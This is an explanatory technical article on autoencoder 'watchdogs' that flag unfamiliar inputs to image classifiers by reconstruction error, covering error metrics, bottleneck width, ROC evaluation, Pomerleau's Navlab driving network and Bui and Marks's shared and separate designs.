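# Autoencoder watchdogs for classifiers: flagging unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error

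## The job of an autoencoder watchdog

An autoencoder watchdog is a neural network that checks whether each new input to a classifier resembles the classifier's training data. The classifier is another neural network, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. If an input does not resemble the training data, the watchdog raises an alarm so that a person or a program can disregard the classifier's answer. The watchdog tests each input by trying to copy it. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its training data after compressing them through a narrow middle layer, and it tends to reproduce anything else badly.

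Classifiers need such a guard because most of them have no way to decline. A typical classifier computes a raw score $l_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax formula then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has two classes, kitten and puppy, and gives a picture raw scores of 3 and 1. The softmax turns these into 88% for kitten. Scores of −3 and −5, which are weak evidence for either class, also give 88% for kitten, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* (Bui and Marks, 2020) gives the example of a kumquat, which a kitten-and-puppy network will label as a kitten or a puppy. This design is usually called closed-set recognition, and *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) contrasts it with settings in which a system has to reject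 unknown objects.

Classifiers often give strange inputs confident labels, so low confidence is not a reliable warning. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a cat-and-dog classifier learns only what separates cats from dogs. An airplane that shares one of those features can get a confident label.

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs, such as the kumquat and the airplane, out-of-distribution, and familiar ones, such as the kittens and puppies, in-distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that familiarity is always relative to a training set. The same kumquat is a familiar input for a fruit classifier. An unfamiliar input may belong to a new class, in which case every available label is wrong, or it may show a known class under new conditions, such as a kitten in a noisy photograph, in which case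 the classifier may still be right.

### Why not add an "everything else" class?

Bui and Marks reject the obvious fix, a third output for all images that are neither kittens nor puppies, because the set of such images is "prohibitively large". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that there are infinitely many classes to reject, so any training set can include only a few of them, and the designer has to hope that those few represent the rest.

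A classifier trained with an extra class for unfamiliar inputs can sometimes reject kinds of input it never saw in training. Dhamija and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with handwritten Latin letters as the extra class, and then tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. With the confidence threshold set so that 1% of the Devanagari characters were accepted as digits, the network accepted and correctly labelled 75% of the real digits, compared with 8% for a network without the extra class. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training with letters also helped the network reject colour photographs, but training with photographs did not help it reject letters. Photographs are so unlike digits that learning to reject them does little to help the network with harder cases.

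Li and colleagues found the same dependence with everyday objects. Their classifier had two proper classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an "everything else" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the proper classes.

If an engineer can list the unfamiliar inputs a classifier is likely to receive, training it with an extra class for them may work well. The watchdog is meant for cases where the engineer can't list them, because its training requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

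### Copying as a test

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder $f$ turns that code back into something of the input's original size. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average difference between $x$ and its copy $f(g(x))$. The middle layer, or bottleneck, is narrow because a wide one could let the network pass every input through unchanged, which would make it useless as a watchdog. In an example from *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022), digit images of 784 pixels pass through a bottleneck of 16 numbers, and the copies remain almost entirely legible.

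The difference between the input and its copy is the reconstruction error. One common measure is the error norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences:

$$E(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the copy and $n$ is the number of pixels. Dividing $E$ by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the root mean square error, or RMSE. Bui and Marks call the error norm $E$ itself the RMSE, so the values they report for their 28 by 28 pixel images are 28 times larger than the RMSE defined here.

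A handwritten 7 reaches a guarded digit classifier as 784 grey values between 0 and 1. The encoder compresses them, the decoder rebuilds an image, and the program computes the error norm. For digits, Bui and Marks measured an average of about 2.4, an RMSE of 0.086. The program then compares the error with a threshold, which *Cascade Watchdog* (Amigo, Bui and Marks, 2021) sets at 5. A typical 7 falls below this, so the system uses the classifier's answer.

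Now a picture of a jacket arrives, also grey and the same size. The encoder produces a code for it, as it does for any 784 numbers. But training fitted the encoder and decoder only to pen strokes, so the copy is usually a poor likeness of the jacket. The average error for clothing in the same experiment was about 7.9, an RMSE of 0.28. An error of that size is above the threshold of 5, so the watchdog raises an alarm and the system discards any digit the classifier assigns to the jacket.

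The threshold is specific to one autoencoder. Bui and Marks (2021), in *Symbiotic Hybrid Neural Network Watchdog For Outlier Detection*, trained another autoencoder on the same digits and got average reconstruction errors of 1.05 for digits and 6.88 for clothing. A threshold of 7 would flag the average clothing image with the first autoencoder but not with the second.

### Error as a rough distance

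The standard explanation for why an autoencoder copies familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones is geometric. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Nearly all points in that space look like television static. Digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of a loop, so they lie on or near a thin curved surface, called a manifold. In *ARES*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) state the assumption that the autoencoder learns this surface from normal data, and that normal inputs lie close to it while anomalies lie far away.

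Bui and Marks call the error a "rough distance measurement" from the surface, and it is worth seeing where the roughness comes from. Whatever the input, the copy is always a point on the surface $M$ of images that the decoder can produce. The error is the distance from the input to that one point, so it can never be less than the distance to the nearest point of $M$:

$$E(x) \ge \min_{m \in M} \lVert x - m \rVert$$

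The reconstruction error can be higher than the lowest error the decoder could achieve, because the encoder may not choose the best code. A familiar input may then get a high error even though the decoder could have reproduced it well.

The other, more serious gap is that $M$ contains everything the decoder can produce, which may include much that never appeared in training. Suppose the training data are points on the line segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder maps any point to the nearest point on the infinite line through those two points. The point (0, 1) gets an error of 0.71, as it should, but (5, 5) gets an error of zero even though it is far from every training example. Ordinary training doesn't rule this out. As *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains, training lowers the error on the training data but doesn't constrain it anywhere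 else.

### What an alarm proves

Bui and Marks argued that an image far from the surface is not a kitten or a puppy, but an image close to it may still be something else that lies there by coincidence. An alarm is therefore "sufficient for detecting anomalies" but not necessary.

An unfamiliar input does not always produce a high reconstruction error. When Amigo and colleagues ran 10,000 clothing images through their digit autoencoder, it flagged 9,347 and missed 653. A second network flagged some of those 653, and the images that both missed had angles, ovals and strokes like those of digits. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns for the same reason against reading the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal, and Bouman and Heskes (2025) discuss the problem at length in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*.

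Some familiar inputs are hard to copy, so a high reconstruction error is not sufficient evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Goodge and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and compared its errors on each digit. On their scale, an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 and low for a 2 or an 8. A single threshold at that level would flag ordinary 2s and 8s, while a malformed 1 could have an abnormal error for its class and still pass. They also give the example of a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. A watchdog on its sensors would tend to raise false alarms about varied but legitimate weekday activity and miss a small, suspicious movement on a Sunday.

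Rarity has a similar effect. Training minimises the average error, and a style of handwriting that appears in a few dozen of 60,000 images barely changes that average, so the autoencoder can end up copying the style poorly. If the watchdog then flags a rare 7 that the classifier would have read correctly, the system loses a correct answer. This is true even if the rare 7 counts as an anomaly, as one could argue in defence of Bui and Marks, since Li and colleagues note that anomaly detection, unlike the detection of a changed source, covers unusual members of the original data. Bui and Marks acknowledge that false alarms happen when they end by saying that the threshold depends on the desired trade-off between detection and false alarms.

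It is safer to treat an alarm as evidence than as proof that an input is unfamiliar. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the watchdog flags 93% of them and 1% of the familiar ones, it will raise 93 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

### Measuring a watchdog

Two rates describe a watchdog at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. An invented example has four familiar digits with errors of 1.6, 2.1, 2.8 and 5.4, and four unfamiliar clothing images with errors of 4.3, 6.9, 8.2 and 9.0.

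| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A good watchdog's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where false alarms are few. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher error than a randomly chosen familiar one. The example has 16 pairs of a digit and a clothing image, and only one is in the wrong order, with an error of 5.4 for the digit and 4.3 for the garment. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar inputs tend to get the lower errors.

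A watchdog with a high AUROC may still be unusable, because an operator has to choose a single threshold. The watchdog in the example has an AUROC of 0.94, but it misses a quarter of the clothing if the operator tolerates no false alarms. Many papers therefore also report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones.

Readers of the original papers may need to check which outcome counts as positive. Bui and Marks (2020) count a digit that the watchdog accepts as a true positive, rather than treating an alarm as the positive outcome. Their printed definitions of "false negative" and "true negative" appear to be swapped.

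### The image sets

Most experiments on watchdogs use a handful of public collections, with one in the role of familiar data and another as the intruder.

- MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 grey images of ten types of clothing, in the same size as MNIST, so that one network can take both without modification.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other things, in 10 and 100 classes.
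- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has colour photographs of the digits on buildings.
- GTSRB, the German traffic sign benchmark, covers 43 kinds of sign. Bui, Amigo and Marks (2021), in *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks*, trained on about 39,000 of its images and used CIFAR photographs as intruders.

### Origins

The method is much older than the name "autoencoder watchdog". Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained an autoencoder on positive examples of a concept and classified new cases by how well it reconstructed them. They called the system Hippo, after the hippocampus, whose role in memory had inspired the design. Hippo's autoencoder was the classifier and did not check a separate network. Pomerleau had already used reconstruction for that kind of check in 1992, to judge when to trust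 a driving network.

Marks came to the idea through work on machinery. In *Detection of shorted-turns in the field winding of turbine-generator rotors* (1996), Streifel, Marks and colleagues used neural feature extraction and novelty detection to find short circuits in power-station generators, and reported successful laboratory experiments. Engineers monitoring such machines may have records only of normal operation. In *Implicit learning in autoencoder novelty assessment* (2002), Thompson, Marks and colleagues proposed autoencoders for that case. They argued that a network that learns to copy normal behaviour implicitly learns what normal behaviour is.

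In 2020 Bui and Marks placed such an autoencoder beside an image classifier and called the autoencoder a watchdog. They presented the work as a proof of concept, using one pair of image sets and a fixed error threshold. Bui developed the technique further in a doctoral thesis at Baylor University, *Neural network watchdog for out-of-distribution input mitigation* (2021).

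## Building the autoencoder and measuring its error

A watchdog trains on the same images as its classifier, but without the labels. Bui and Marks trained both networks on 50,000 MNIST digits, used another 10,000 to check progress during training, and tested the networks on a separate 10,000.

Their encoder begins with two convolution layers. A convolution layer slides small filters across the image and records how well each patch matches each filter, producing a stack of new images called feature maps. A flatten layer then puts all the map values in one row, and a dense layer combines them into the few numbers of the latent code. The decoder mirrors these steps, turning the code into maps and the maps into an image. The later autoencoder by Amigo and colleagues has a code of 16 numbers, one for every 49 pixels. Its last layers turn 64 maps of 14 by 14 values into 32 maps of 28 by 28, and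 then into a single 28 by 28 image.

According to Bouman and Heskes, most layers in such a network usually apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, while the connections to and from the bottleneck are often linear. The last layer usually applies a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the copy has the same range as the input pixels.

Ready-made code needs checking. Seldon's *Auto-Encoder*, a manual page for an outlier-detection library, gives an encoder and a decoder for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder's three convolution layers each halve the height and width, leaving 512 maps of 4 by 4, or 8,192 numbers, but the decoder takes 1,024. The two connect only if the engineer adds a flatten layer and a dense layer between them.

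Training starts from random weights. The program copies a batch of images, computes the mean squared error over all their pixels, changes every weight slightly to lower the error, and moves on to the next batch. If a class has few images, the engineer can add altered versions of them, as Bui and colleagues did for traffic signs, using methods such as rotation, cropping, flipping and conversion to grey. Training on altered images also widens the range of images that the autoencoder copies well, so a watchdog trained on flipped signs will probably accept a mirror-image sign.

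Held-out images are necessary because an autoencoder's error on its training images underestimates its error on new images of the same kind. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) reports lower errors on the chest X-rays used for training than on new X-rays of healthy people. A threshold based on training errors would therefore be too low and cause extra false alarms.

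The autoencoder does not need to be large. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared detection methods on seven medical image datasets, using a small autoencoder with 2.35 million weights as the baseline. Doubling the height and width of the input images lowered the AUROC slightly on all seven datasets. Adding layers or filters never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.03.

### The linear case

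An autoencoder without any nonlinear functions is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the data have an average of zero. The encoder multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W^\top$ to get a code of $k$ numbers, and the decoder multiplies the code by $W$, whose columns are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. The copy $\hat{x} = WW^\top x$ is then the point directly below $x$ on the flat subspace that those directions span. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is at a right angle to $\hat{x}$, so by Pythagoras

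$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - \lVert W^\top x \rVert^2$$

Training cannot change the first term on the right. It can lower the average error only by making the second term as large as possible on average, which means choosing the $k$ directions along which the data vary most. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the proof for any number of dimensions. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the main directions, the lowest possible average squared error is the sum of the variances that the code leaves out, $\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$

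This is the same solution as principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method. A trained linear autoencoder may encode inputs differently from PCA, but Bouman and Heskes show that the decoder undoes the difference, so both methods produce the same copies.

In a small example, each input has two values, the data is scattered around the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the bottleneck holds one number. The best direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. For the input (3, 1), the encoder computes $(3 + 1)/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$, and the decoder turns this into $2.83 \times (1, 1)/\sqrt{2} = (2, 2)$. The input and the copy differ by 1 in each value, so the error norm is $\sqrt{1 + 1} = 1.41$ and the RMSE is $\sqrt{2/2} = 1$. The copy is the nearest point on the line, so the error norm here is exactly the input's distance to the surface.

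An autoencoder for real images needs a curved surface, because a flat subspace that contains two images also contains their average. The average of a left-leaning 1 and a right-leaning 1 is a faint X, so a linear autoencoder that reproduces both 1s perfectly also reproduces the X perfectly. Nonlinear layers let the surface curve. For example, Bouman and Heskes trained small nonlinear autoencoders with a one-number bottleneck on points scattered around a parabola.

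A nonlinear autoencoder does not always have lower error than a linear one, though. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with two hidden directions, one of which does not affect the correlations that PCA uses. The linear autoencoder had lower error on held-out data than the simplest nonlinear one, even though it found only one of the directions and the nonlinear one found both. An engineer who picks the network with the lowest held-out error may therefore pick one that has learned less about the data.

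### RMSE and the error norm

The literature uses four versions of squared error, often under the wrong name. They are the sum of the squared pixel differences, their mean (MSE), the square root of the mean (RMSE), and the error norm, which for $n$ pixels is $\sqrt{n}$ times the RMSE.

Bui and Marks use "RMSE" to mean the error norm, which they say ranges from 0 to 28. They explain the upper limit as the number of pixels times the largest pixel value, but that product is 784, and 28 is its square root. If all 784 pixels of an image are wrong by the full range of 1, the error norm is 28 and the RMSE is 1. The table converts Bui and Marks's two averages, and the threshold used by Amigo and colleagues, as if each were the error of a single digit-sized image.

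| | Error norm | Sum of squares | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average digit | 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.0073 | 0.086 |
| Threshold | 5 | 25 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| Average clothing image | 7.9 | 62.4 | 0.080 | 0.28 |

For images of one size, all four versions rank the images in the same order, so they give the same ROC curve and AUROC. The threshold, however, depends on the version. Seldon's library scores images by MSE, so an engineer who carried over the threshold of 5 would never get an alarm, since the MSE of these images cannot exceed 1. The threshold also depends on image size. For a CIFAR photograph, which has 3,072 values, an error norm of 5 is an RMSE of only 0.09.

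Bouman and Heskes have the same problem as the Baylor papers. They define their error as a mean, but report a lowest error of 8.47 for one set of digits with pixels between 0 and 1. That value is impossible for a mean, so it is presumably a sum.

### Where squared error goes wrong

Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so one bright region can dominate the score. Suppose the autoencoder's copy of a 5-by-5-pixel image lacks a bright 2-by-2 patch, so that those four pixels are each off by 0.8 and the other 21 by 0.1. The squared differences add up to 2.56 for the patch and 0.21 for the rest. The patch covers 16% of the image but accounts for 92% of the sum, and it raises the RMSE from 0.10 to 0.33.

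This helps if the patch is a foreign object, but it causes a false alarm if the patch is the glint of a lamp on an ordinary traffic sign. Summing absolute instead of squared differences would cut the patch's share to 60%, but Cai and colleagues found that the two measures performed about equally well on most of their medical datasets.

Small or dim anomalies, by contrast, can be hard to detect from the average error. No autoencoder copies familiar images perfectly, and Cai and colleagues note that the ordinary errors across a whole image can outweigh the error at an anomaly of moderate brightness. Seldon's library has an option to average only the pixels with the largest errors. Averaging only the worst 20% of pixels in the 5 by 5 image raises the MSE from 0.11 to 0.51. Seldon's *AE outlier detection on CIFAR10* demonstrates the option on photographs with patches of random noise. The option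 also raises the scores of familiar images, so an engineer who uses it needs a new threshold.

An image can also have a low squared error simply because it was easy to copy. If no pixel of a digit-sized image is brighter than 0.15, even an all-black copy has an error norm of at most 4.2, below the threshold of 5. *NAE, Statistically* (2026) notes more generally that when normal and anomalous data differ in complexity, the MSE score mainly reflects how easily each compresses.

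### Correlation and structural similarity

Other scores compare the pattern of the two images. Write $y$ for the copy, $\mu$ for the mean of an image's pixels, $\sigma^2$ for their variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance of the input and the copy. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

The correlation equals 1 for a perfect copy, and also for a copy that is uniformly brighter or has less contrast, because subtracting the means removes brightness and dividing by the standard deviations removes contrast. This is useful when lighting varies between pictures, but harmful when a change in brightness is itself the fault. Correlation is undefined if either image is a uniform grey.

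Structural similarity (SSIM) also takes account of brightness and contrast:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

The first fraction compares the average brightness, and the second compares the contrast and the pattern. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Programs normally compute SSIM in small windows across the image and average the results. For both SSIM and correlation, a high score means a good copy, so the watchdog flags an input when its score falls below the threshold.

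The scores can disagree even on an image of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

| Copy | RMSE | Correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 (brighter) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (half as bright) | 0.22 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 (uniform grey) | 0.16 | none | 0.03 |

The uniform grey copy has lost the whole pattern. It still has a lower RMSE than the half-bright copy, though its SSIM is far worse.

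Bui and colleagues used SSIM for their traffic-sign watchdog, but the formula in their paper adds the two numerators, where the standard formula multiplies them. Comparing an image with itself should give exactly 1, but the printed formula gives 11.9 for an image with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. The example scores in the paper run from 0.75 to 0.97, so the program probably used the standard formula. Anyone who rebuilds the watchdog should do the same.

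Which score detects more depends on the images. Cai and colleagues trained the same autoencoder with different error measures, using each measure as the score too. Changing from squared error to SSIM raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.809 on one set of chest X-rays and from 0.859 to 0.927 on brain scans, but lowered it from 0.790 to 0.676 for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina. A third measure, perceptual loss, compares the input and the copy after both have passed through a network trained on ordinary photographs. It beat squared error on six of the seven sets, by as much as 0.39, but it requires that additional network. These are all medical tasks without a classifier. The experiment also changed the training along with the score, so it doesn't show the effect of changing only the score of a trained watchdog.

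### How wide to make the bottleneck

A wider bottleneck nearly always gives better copies of familiar images, and eventually of unfamiliar ones too. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) tested widths of 4, 8 and 12 on particle-collision data, with five networks for each. In the ordinary autoencoders, reconstruction error fell as the width grew, but detection generally got worse and varied more between networks.

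In the extreme case, the network passes its input through unchanged. Cai, Chen and Cheng argue that it cannot do this for every input if the bottleneck is less than half as wide as the layer before it. Their proof counts equations and unknowns, but basic linear algebra gives a stronger result. A linear bottleneck of $d$ numbers can preserve at most $d$ independent directions, so any narrowing prevents it from copying every input perfectly. Neither result guarantees a working watchdog, because the network may still copy the unfamiliar inputs it actually receives. The same paper describes the ideal code as one that holds all the information in normal images and nothing more. Ordinary training encourages the network to keep that information but not to exclude the rest, so the engineer has to narrow the bottleneck to exclude it.

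Too narrow a bottleneck garbles legitimate inputs. These are AUROCs from Cai and colleagues for four of the medical sets:

| Width | Chest X-rays | Brain scans | Retinas | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 | 0.760 | 0.758 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 | 0.790 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.833 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 | 0.684 | 0.610 |

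A width of 4 is the best of these for X-rays and retinas but a poor choice for brain scans, which vary more from one healthy person to another. At a width of 1, brain scans with tumours tend to get lower errors than healthy ones, probably because the tumour scans in this set are darker. A network that can reproduce very little of an image will make its largest errors on bright images. Ranking the brain scans by darkness alone separates those with tumours from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.804.

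The skin lesion set may be the closest match to a watchdog's usual job, because its abnormal images show a different type of lesion, much as a jacket is a different type of thing from a digit. In the other three sets, an abnormal image is a normal one with something added. A wide bottleneck did not worsen detection on the lesion set. Cai and colleagues suggest that such images are too far from the training data for extra width to help the network copy them. They could not confirm this on their other set of this kind, microscope images of tissue, because the autoencoder failed there at every width.

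The most common way to find a starting bottleneck width in recent work is to train autoencoders of different widths, plot the error against the width, and look for the point where the curve flattens. *Learning the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Trajectories* (2026) does this for a physics simulation. *FiGuRO* (2026) calls a version of the method the "loss cliff" and describes it as a rough estimate of the smallest adequate bottleneck.

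Guo (2026), in *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, avoids the training by going back to the linear case. The engineer chooses the share $\delta$ of the total variance that the copies may lose, and the rule picks the smallest width $c$ for which

$$\frac{\lambda_{c+1} + \lambda_{c+2} + \dots}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots} \le \delta$$

If the data in the earlier example had a variance of 9 along the line and 1 across it, one number would be enough for a limit of 10% but not for 1%. Guo applies the rule to small blocks of an image, to suit convolutional networks. With a limit of 1%, the rule predicted exactly the width that trained nonlinear networks needed on ten of thirteen image sets, and was one channel off on the other three. With looser limits, the trained networks needed less width than the rule predicted, so for a watchdog the rule is more useful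 as an upper bound on the width than as a target.

A third approach estimates how many independent ways the data vary. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) does this from the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours. The bottleneck may need to be a little wider than the estimate. For example, points on a circle vary in only one way, but a continuous code needs two numbers to distinguish them all.

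All three methods use only familiar data, so they can show when a bottleneck is too narrow but not when it is wide enough to copy unfamiliar images well too. The best widths in the table come from tests on abnormal images, which an engineer may not have. Without such images, a sensible choice is the narrowest bottleneck that still copies held-out familiar images well. If a few kinds of unfamiliar image are available, it is better to compare several widths on some kinds and keep the others for the final test.

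## Training the watchdog apart from the classifier or inside it

Training an autoencoder does not require the classifier, so an engineer can train the two networks separately. Each new image then goes to both, and no information passes between them. The alarm affects only whether the system uses the classifier's label.

A watchdog trained separately can guard a classifier that the engineer cannot alter, such as one that a supplier sells without revealing its weights or that a regulator has approved in its present form. The engineer still needs images like those in the supplier's training set to train the watchdog. The drawback is that the two networks duplicate work, since both begin by extracting features such as edges and strokes from the same image.

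A shared watchdog avoids the duplication by using the classifier's first layers as its encoder. Their output, the latent code, goes to a decoder, which builds the copy, and to the remaining classifier layers, which compute the label. Bui and Marks expected this to make the watchdog more precise as well as faster, since the copy and the label depend on the same early layers. This is plausible because if those layers lose an unusual feature of an image, the later layers cannot use it for the label, and a poor copy may reveal the loss. But a code that works well for reconstruction may not work well for classification, or vice versa.

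### One loss for two tasks

Training a shared network minimizes a weighted sum of a classification loss and a reconstruction loss:

$$L = w_c\,(-\log p_y) + w_r\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $p_y$ is the softmax probability that the network gives to the correct class. The first term, the cross-entropy, is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The label layers affect only the first term, and the decoder affects only the second. The encoder affects both, so each training step changes it in a direction that compromises between the two tasks.

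Giving the classification and reconstruction losses equal weights does not give them equal influence. Suppose a network assigns 95% probability to a digit's correct class and reconstructs the digit with an MSE of 0.0073. The classification term is then 0.051, about seven times the reconstruction term. Summing the squared differences instead of averaging them increases the reconstruction term 784-fold to 5.7, which is far larger than the classification term. The weights are therefore meaningful only together with the exact losses they apply to.

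Published weights vary accordingly. Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, got their best accuracy from a deep network on CIFAR-10 by weighting the labels at 0.01 and the reconstruction at 1. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, used 1 for both. They suggest raising the reconstruction weight as far as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out familiar images, though they were satisfied with their first setting and did not tune it.

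### Pomerleau's driving network

The shared arrangement dates from 1992, when a network of this kind steered a test vehicle called Navlab. The network in Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* took in a camera image of 30 rows and 32 columns and indicated a steering direction through a row of 30 output units. A small layer of hidden units between the input and output learned to encode the position and orientation of road edges and lane markings. Pomerleau added a second set of 960 outputs, one for each input value, and trained the network to steer and to reproduce its input from the same hidden units. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile and the network learned from several hundred images.

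Pomerleau tested the network on a new quarter-mile road that began as a single lane, like the training road, and then became a two-lane street. The program calculated the reconstruction error as 1 minus the correlation between each image and its copy. Pomerleau compared this with the steering error, the difference between the network's steering curve and a human driver's. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92. At a fork and on the two-lane stretch, the copies were poor and the steering was wrong.

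The figure is impressive, but it comes from one short drive in which the road changed from familiar to unfamiliar. If two errors are both low before such a change and high after it, they will correlate strongly, even if the reconstruction error doesn't help predict which of two familiar images the network will handle worse. Pomerleau (1994), in *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving*, still presented the technique as one for "a restricted class" of networks.

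Pomerleau used the signal in several ways:

- **Speed.** The vehicle drove faster when the copy was more accurate.
- **Position.** If a rough map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in reconstruction error indicated that the vehicle had reached it.
- **Choice of network.** Several networks, each trained on one type of road, ran in parallel, and the system steered with the one that copied the image best. Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads in this way, at up to 30 miles per hour.

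An engineer could train each of these networks separately and add it later without retraining the others. Because the error measures each network's reliability independently of the others, high errors from all of them would show that none was fit for the current road.

Pomerleau saw a "serious potential shortcoming" in the design: to copy the whole image, the hidden units have to encode features irrelevant to steering, which may leave less capacity for the relevant ones. The tests had shown no such harm, and Gluck, who later helped make Hippo, had told Pomerleau that learning to copy often improved a network's performance on new inputs. If harm did appear, Pomerleau proposed using separate hidden units for steering and copying. That would come close to a separate watchdog, and Pomerleau did not know whether the reconstruction error would still predict steering errors.

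### The shared watchdog on digits and clothing

Bui and Marks compared the two arrangements in 2021. They built five shared networks with the same layout but different loss weights, along with a separate classifier and autoencoder. They trained all of them on 60,000 MNIST digits for ten passes and tested them on 10,000 new digits and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. The table's errors are average error norms, and the gap and ratio are calculated from them.

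| Network (label weight / copy weight) | Digit error | Clothing error | Gap | Ratio | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 1.05 | 6.88 | 5.84 | 6.6 | 98.81% |
| Shared, 0 / 1 | 1.04 | 6.90 | 5.86 | 6.6 | 11.92% |
| Shared, 0.25 / 0.75 | 1.70 | 7.37 | 5.68 | 4.3 | 97.88% |
| Shared, 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.98 | 6.68 | 4.70 | 3.4 | 98.43% |
| Shared, 0.75 / 0.25 | 2.36 | 8.31 | 5.95 | 3.5 | 98.52% |
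| Shared, 1 / 0 | 13.20 | 11.39 | −1.81 | 0.9 | 98.83% |

In the abstract, Bui and Marks write that the shared watchdog "performs better" than the separate one. In the conclusion, they claim better training and evaluation performance but write only that classification "closely matches" that of the separate arrangement. The table doesn't support the claim that the shared watchdog is better at detection. For the mixed weightings, the gap between clothing and digits is about the same as for the separate watchdog or smaller, and the ratio is much lower.

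The ratio matters because some clothing is easier to reconstruct than the average garment. With the separate watchdog, a garment with a third of the average clothing error would have an error of 2.3, more than twice that of an average digit. With the network that has a label weight of 0.75, such a garment would have an error of 2.8, barely above the average digit's 2.4. This comparison is only suggestive, because the detection rate depends on how widely the errors vary around each average, which the paper doesn't report.

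Bui and Marks also plotted ROC curves for the guarded classifiers, using the same alarm threshold of 6.5 for every network. This makes the comparison poor because the networks have different typical errors. The equally weighted network's average error on clothing, 6.68, is barely above the threshold, so many clothing images probably pass without raising an alarm. It would be fairer to give each network its own threshold, chosen to produce the same false alarm rate.

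The shared network with no weight on labels had nearly the same errors as the separate autoencoder, so the shared layout did no harm by itself. Digit errors rose only when the encoder also had to learn the labels, and they rose further as the weight on the labels increased, which helps to explain the lower ratios.

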